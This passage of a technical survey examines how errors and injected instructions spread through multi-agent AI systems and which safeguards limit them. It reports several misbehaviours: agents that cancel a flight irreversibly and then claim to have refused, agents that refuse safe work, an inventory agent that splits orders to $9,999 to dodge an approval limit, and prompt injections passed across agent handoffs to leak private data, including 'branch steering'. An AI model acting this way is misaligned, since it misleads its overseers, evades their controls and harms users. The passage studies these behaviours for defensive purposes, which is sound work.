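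### From forecast to decision

A forecast matters only if it changes the decision. Say that paying today earns a discount of 50 euros and that a wrong payment costs 1,000. If $q$ is the probability that the payment is wrong, paying is worthwhile when

$$(1-q) \times 50 > q \times 1000, \quad \text{or} \quad q < \frac{50}{1050} \approx 4.8\%.$$

With the invented figures from earlier, a payer that considers only its own mistakes estimates $q$ at 2% and pays, while one that also allows for inherited errors estimates it at about 14% and waits. Improving a forecast from 3% to 1% would not change the decision.

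*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents recognise when they shouldn't act. In one example, a user asks a travel agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure. A careful agent would check that such a seat is available before cancelling. Some agents carried out the irreversible action first and then claimed to have refused. A reviewer who read only the final message would count such a harmful run as safe. Agents can also err by refusing work they could safely have done, and the benchmark uses paired tasks to account for this.

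This pattern may arise because the agent didn't foresee the problem until the booking failed, or because it foresaw the problem and cancelled anyway. Behaviour alone doesn't show which. A test to distinguish them would record the agent's forecast before the action, compare it with what happened, and check whether agents that predicted harm were less likely to go ahead. Some evidence suggests that agents can fail to act on what they know. In Zhang, Kweon and Han's experiment, for example, an agent rebooked a step it had just noted as done.

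Giving agents an explicit option to quit may help. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* reports that agents become safer when they can quit selectively. This safety gain doesn't require much foresight, since an agent that quit at random would also cause less harm. But random quitting would lower the helpfulness score, so that score is as informative as the safety score.

### Judges that share the agent's errors

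Tracing failures and predicting consequences both often end with one language model judging another's work. The judge may make the same mistakes as the agent because it has the same weaknesses, especially if it is the same model, or because it relies on the same evidence, and these problems need different remedies.

The evidence on shared weaknesses is mixed. In and colleagues found that repeated attempts by one model disagreed much less than attempts by different models. Asking one model three times therefore repeats many of its errors. Combining three different models gave a ranking score of 0.479–0.496 on hand-built systems, compared with 0.440 for the best single model asked three times. They recommend mixing models from different families, but the figures support this only weakly, because a trio of only OpenAI models already scored 0.479 and the trios that did better included Claude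 Sonnet 4.5, the strongest single model.

A model can also be much better at spotting errors than its behaviour as an agent suggests. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which Chen and colleagues gave models wrong claims in maths and logic problems and varied only the apparent source. Models explicitly corrected a claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or a memory than when it appeared as their own earlier thought. So a second copy of the same model may catch errors that the first let pass, if it receives them as someone else's work.

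That would not have helped the clerk's company. A reader can find a wrong step in a proof by checking the proof, but nothing in the old note shows that ten units are missing. A judge from another model family that reads only the note and the summary will approve the payment, while a copy of the payer that reads the warehouse table will probably stop it. Wang and Mannby's aggregators likewise repeated nearly every error until they received the source record. The judge in Naagarajan and Streif's detection test called 99% of runs failures. It had a similar handicap, because a successful run could end with the same polite handover as a failed one.

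*Verifying the Verifiers* tests the effect of access to evidence more directly. Its judges had to decide why coding agents had failed, including whether the task itself was defective. Some judges read only text, some could also browse the files, and some could run code and tests in a sandbox. The best judge, GPT-5.2 Codex with a sandbox, agreed with human annotators at a Cohen's kappa of 0.833, compared with 0.929 among the annotators themselves. Other models gained less from the same access, so the benefit depends on how well the judge can use the evidence. The weaker judges also tended to blame the task when the agent was at fault. Taking a vote among them would not correct this bias, because they would mostly make the same mistake.

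## Limiting the spread

A judge that reads the warehouse table can stop a wrong payment at the last moment. A developer can also act earlier, or make the payment less costly if it does go through. As a rough guide, the expected harm from one kind of error is

$$R = e \times a \times (1-c) \times h,$$

where $e$ is the probability that the error enters the system, $a$ is the probability that an agent adopts it, $c$ is the probability that something corrects it in time, and $h$ is the cost if nothing does. Suppose that 10% of delivery notes are out of date, the agents adopt 90% of the wrong figures, a later check catches half of those, and each wrong payment costs 1,000 euros. The expected harm is then 45 euros a run. Every safeguard works by changing at least one of these factors.

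| Aim | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| Fewer errors enter | Removing old documents; testing agents before deployment |
| Agents adopt fewer errors | Access to the source, which protected Wang and Mannby's aggregators; checks on each claim |
| Earlier correction | Gates at each handoff; returning a faulty message to its sender |
| Less harm | Gates and trust requirements before state-changing actions; limits on payments |

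A cap on the amount of a payment, or a day's delay before the bank sends the money, reduces the harm even from errors that no check has found.

### Testing before deployment

Testing can find weak agents before they do real work. Reid and colleagues wrote a guide to such tests for Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. It describes six failure modes in systems where one organisation controls every agent.

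| Failure mode | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | One agent's lapse becomes the premise of other agents' work |
| Inter-agent communication failures | A message loses information, or its receiver misreads it |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models make the same mistake |
| Conformity bias | Agents agree with one another instead of checking |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent fails to allow for what others know or are about to do |
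| Mixed motive dynamics | Agents pursue their own targets at the organisation's expense |

Some of these failures happen even though each agent does its own job well. In one invented example, a retailer's inventory agent orders stock for a 300% rise in demand while a pricing agent raises prices by 250%, so customers stop buying. In another, an inventory agent has to keep products in stock while a cash-flow agent has to limit the money tied up in them. When the cash-flow agent starts requiring approval for orders above $10,000, the inventory agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999.

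A trace alone may not distinguish monoculture collapse, in which agents fail from a common cause, from conformity bias, in which an error spreads between them. A tester can question each agent alone and then repeat the question with made-up answers attributed to its peers. An agent that answers wrongly only the second time is conforming.

Reid and colleagues recommend testing in four stages:

1. Simulations present the agents with simplified problems.
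2. Sandbox tests add realistic constraints but keep the agents away from real systems.
3. Pilot programmes use the agents for real work on a small scale, with extra supervision.
4. Full deployment continues with monitoring, both for known failures and for new ones.

Each stage exposes the organisation to more harm, so testers should explain any surprising result before they move on.

The guide applies this method to the factory whose forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units as 105K. The testers would first measure how accurately that agent reads charts in many styles and number formats. They would then plant the wrong figure in a sandbox and add up what the other agents spend on materials, overtime and transport because of it. Finally, they would show the resulting plans to a supply-chain manager and time how long the manager takes to trace the problem to its source. Together, these tests give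 some idea of all four factors in the formula.

Simulation is the main tool before deployment, but it leaves a lot out. Short runs can miss behaviour that agents develop over time, and tidy inputs can hide problems that messy ones would cause. More realism helps only partly, because a simulation can resemble companies in general but not the one that will use the system. Even a pilot can mislead if extra supervisors fix problems that would return once they left.

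To allow for this, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate $p$ by a safety factor $n$. With a factor of 3, a 2% failure rate in simulation becomes an estimate of 6% in use. Choosing $n$ requires a judgement about how realistic the simulation is. The method also fails when a simulation produces no failures, because the estimate is then zero whatever the factor. If the true rate were 1%, 300 runs would still produce no failures about 5% of the time. And if every note in a simulated invoice system is accurate, the system will never pay an invoice because of an outdated note, however often it runs. The tester has to anticipate this problem and add an outdated note to the simulation.

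### Checking each claim

Because tests miss some errors, a developer may also want to check messages while the agents work. Xie and colleagues built a layer that intercepts every message between agents without changing which agents can write to which. In their spread model, the layer should lower the transmission probability and raise the recovery probability.

The layer keeps a lineage graph. Each node is a claim with its source and time, and arrows show which claims support or contradict others. The graph also records whether each claim is confirmed or unverified. A message goes through five steps:

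1. GPT-4o-mini splits the message into atomic claims, the smallest statements that a program can check separately. "All 50 units arrived, so the invoice is due" contains at least two.
2. A small model trained to judge whether one text supports another compares each claim with the confirmed ones. The claim becomes Green if it follows from them, Red if it contradicts them and Yellow if neither holds. The layer adds Green claims to the confirmed part of the graph.
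3. A policy decides which Yellow claims to verify.
4. For those claims, the layer looks up evidence in a knowledge base and GPT-4o-mini judges it. The claim turns Green if it proves true and Red if it proves false. Otherwise it stays Yellow.
5. If any claim is Red, the layer holds the whole message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. After $K$ failed attempts, the layer drops the claims that are still Red. It forwards Yellow ones with a warning but does not confirm them.

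The three policies differ in which Yellow claims they verify. Speed verifies none of them and passes them on with a tag. Balanced verifies only those from hubs, such as agents that summarise or decide, and Strict verifies them all. Speed therefore confirms only claims that follow from already confirmed ones, so its protection depends on which facts the graph contains at the start.

Xie and colleagues planted one false claim per run in MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph systems. They compared the layer with three other defences. With self-reflection, each agent reviews its own message before sending it. AGrail replaces any message it judges unsafe with a placeholder. A control-flow guard checks only whether one agent may hand over to another. In the table, a run is protected if its final product does not contain the false claim, and it is a safe completion if the product is also usable.

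| Defence | Protected runs | Safe completions | Tokens per safe completion | Seconds per safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |
| Self-reflection | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Control-flow guard | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |

The abstract's figure of at least 89% of runs protected is an average for Speed, the policy that verifies least, and protection was much lower in some settings. When the false claim cited company policy, Speed protected only 58.3% of LangGraph runs. When the claim was presented as a security warning, all three policies protected 76.7% of LangGraph runs, so the extra verification made no difference.

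The averages also include plainly worded claims, which rarely spread even without a defence. Excluding them lowers Speed's average to about 86% and self-reflection's to about 6%.

AGrail and the control-flow guard kept out many false claims but usually made the output unusable. In AutoGen, with the appeal to company policy, AGrail protected 89.2% of runs, but none of them produced a usable result. Replacing a whole message probably discards too much. The comparison with Balanced and Strict isn't entirely even, because those two could consult a knowledge base, while the other defences had only the normal task materials. A control-flow guard also isn't designed to judge claims.

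Finding errors is of little use unless the layer also blocks them. When Xie and colleagues kept the checks but switched off blocking, the layer protected 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% without any defence, and token use rose from 7,365 to 34,991.

Strict used 87% more tokens than Balanced and protected only about one more run in 100. If the extra 27,000 tokens per run cost 10 cents, each additional protected run costs about 10 euros. But every run in this test contained a false claim. If only one run in 50 does in normal use, the cost rises to about 500 euros per additional protected run. That might be acceptable for a system that makes payments but not for one that drafts memos.

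### When the layer confirms a false claim

Suppose the knowledge base contains the old delivery note, so the layer confirms that 50 units arrived. The analyst's statement that the order is complete follows from this and becomes Green. If another agent then reads the warehouse table and reports the correct figure of 40 units, that claim contradicts a confirmed one and becomes Red. The layer returns the agent's message for rewriting, with the old note as evidence. If the agent keeps reporting 40, the layer eventually deletes the figure.

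The layer would then protect the error from correction. Xie and colleagues did not test this case, but it follows from their rules, which include no step for withdrawing a confirmation.

A claim can also enter the confirmed part of the graph because the comparison model makes a mistake. In a test on claims labelled by people, the small model gave a Green label to 2.3% of the claims that did not follow, compared with 20.5% for GPT-4o-mini. One in five of the small model's Green labels was wrong, but the percentages suggest a test of about 52 claims in which it gave only five Green labels, too few to estimate well how often they are wrong.

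A better comparison model would not help if the knowledge base were wrong. It would be safer to reopen a confirmed claim whenever an independent source contradicts it, and then consult the best available record. The lineage graph would make this practical, since a program could follow its arrows to find every claim that relied on a withdrawn one.

### Labels for origin and trust

Information-flow control doesn't try to establish whether a claim is true. It tracks where data came from and restricts what the system may do with them. In the simplest version, each piece of data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). If $z$ is derived from $x$ and $y$, its label is

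$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y,$$

as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) writes the rule. The symbol $\sqcup$ means that $z$ is trusted only if both $x$ and $y$ are. A summary of a trusted table and an untrusted email is therefore untrusted. Other labels can protect secrets, for instance by letting data derived from two files go only to people who may read both.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), presents FIDES, a system meant mainly to stop prompt injection, in which a document contains instructions that a model may follow as if the user had written them. FIDES permits a state-changing action only if it is based on trusted data. The program, rather than the model, applies this rule, so it holds even when the model has been fooled.

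The rule blocks a lot of useful work when applied naively. Once an untrusted document is in a model's context, the program treats everything the model writes afterwards as untrusted, because it can't trace which parts of the context influenced the output. Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. An ordinary GPT-4o agent completed 84% of the tasks on average across the four areas, but only 42% with the rule applied.

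FIDES recovers some of that loss by storing untrusted data in variables and showing the main model only their names. The main model can still use a tool to send a variable's contents to someone. If it needs information about the contents, a second model without tools reads them and can return an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. This raised average task success to 50% with the rule in force. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES's success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the ordinary agent's under the same rule. No attack broke the rule, whereas 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent when the rule was not in force.

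The loss was large in banking, where the ordinary agent completed 98.8% of tasks without the rule and FIDES completed 52.5% with it. Many of these tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as scheduling a payment, and the rule forbids this. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o confused the variables.

### CaMeL and systems of several agents

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates the work more strictly. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. A second model, again without tools, reads the untrusted data. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on this design, CaMeL also tags each value with its sources and permitted readers and checks these tags at every tool call. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the program runs but cannot add steps to the program.

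*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when agents pass work to one another. In their example, an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent each ran CaMeL. The first two safely handled a planted instruction from the database as untrusted data. The orchestrator then copied the text into its message to the notification agent, which treated the message as the user's request. The text lost its untrusted label in that handoff, and the notification agent sent private data to an outsider.

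Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each message separate channels for instructions and data. It blocks any call whose instruction depends on a tool result, and keeps labels attached to data that pass between agents. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9% of runs across five models without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The benefit varied greatly between models. Even without CaMeL, none of the 949 attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded, although the researchers warn that stronger attacks might.

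AssetOpsBench is a benchmark in which an orchestrator delegates professional tasks to four agents. Running CaMeL in each agent lowered task success by 21.6 points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered success by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two. The loss therefore seems to shrink as models improve, perhaps because CaMeL requires a model to write its program before seeing any data. The researchers also had to describe the format of every tool's results in advance, because the programs would often have failed otherwise.

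### An untrusted note and a trusted one

Suppose the invoice system labels suppliers' delivery notes as untrusted and the warehouse table as trusted. The analyst's summary of the old note inherits the untrusted label, and so does the payer's tool call. The program blocks the payment without checking whether 50 is right. It would also block a payment based only on a correct note, so the payer has to check the warehouse table, which lists 40.

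This works only if the payment rule covers every way the note can influence the decision. If CaMeL's limit on new steps is the only protection, the program might contain the line "pay if the note lists 50 units", and the note would then trigger the payment by selecting a branch, without adding a step. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and they ran their tests without the extra rules that could prevent it.

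FIDES has a similar gap if the developer uses one of its optional exceptions, which lets a policy accept a yes-or-no answer from untrusted data. The rationale is that a single bit can hardly carry a hidden instruction. But the answer may still decide whether a payment is made, for example when the question is whether the full order has arrived, so payments should not qualify for this exception.

A trust label records who could have written a document, but not whether its contents are still correct. Suppose the company trusts the notes because known suppliers upload them through a secure website. The system then trusts the old note, the summary and the tool call, and pays for ten missing units without breaking a rule.

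A more specific rule could require the count to come from the warehouse table. Labels could also include dates, with derived data taking the oldest date among their inputs. The program could then reject a count from last month. To write these rules, the developer has to know which source is better and how quickly it goes out of date, and neither rule would help if the staff had miscounted.

### Contracts between stages

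Tests, claim checks and labels each cover only part of the problem. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose linking separate checks through contracts. In each contract, a layer guarantees a property with a given probability if an assumption holds. One layer's guarantee becomes the next layer's assumption.

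Their argument rests on three premises:

1. A safe action has to match the user's intent and the rules, take place in conditions where the system may act, and stay within safe limits while it happens.
2. The information needed to check these properties becomes available at different times: before the system observes the world, after it has estimated the state but before it acts, and during the action.
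3. No check can certify a property before the necessary information exists.

They conclude that safe agents need at least three layers, which they call user, operational and functional. In their example, a care robot has to visit three rooms, bring water if needed and avoid disturbing anyone who is resting. The user layer rejects a plan that omits the water. The operational layer blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. The functional layer controls the robot's movements.

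The third premise is hard to dispute, but the argument shows only when checks have to happen, not how many separate programs should carry them out. A single program that checked at all three times would, in their terms, contain the three layers implicitly. The argument also fits robots better than payments. In the invoice system, the user layer would make sure the plan keeps the clerk's condition, and the operational layer would read the current warehouse count. The functional layer would do little more than check the amount and account and prevent a second payment.

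If the layers meet their guarantees with probabilities $p_U$, $p_O$ and $p_F$, all three guarantees hold with probability at least $p_U + p_O + p_F - 2$, because at worst the failure probabilities add up, as in a chain of agents. These probabilities are hard to estimate because the steps in a trace depend on one another and conditions change after deployment. Bensalem and colleagues list both problems as unsolved, along with the extension to systems of several agents. They sketch the architecture but do not test it.

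They also leave open how to turn informal intent into something a program can check. A gate can check the clerk's condition by comparing two numbers, but a count of 50 might include ten damaged units, or units that belong to another order. If a language model translates the request and drops a condition, the later layers will enforce the wrong contract, and a 99% guarantee will apply to that contract instead of to what the user wanted. Showing the clerk the finished condition in ordinary words would catch some of these mistakes, because only the clerk knows whether damaged units count.
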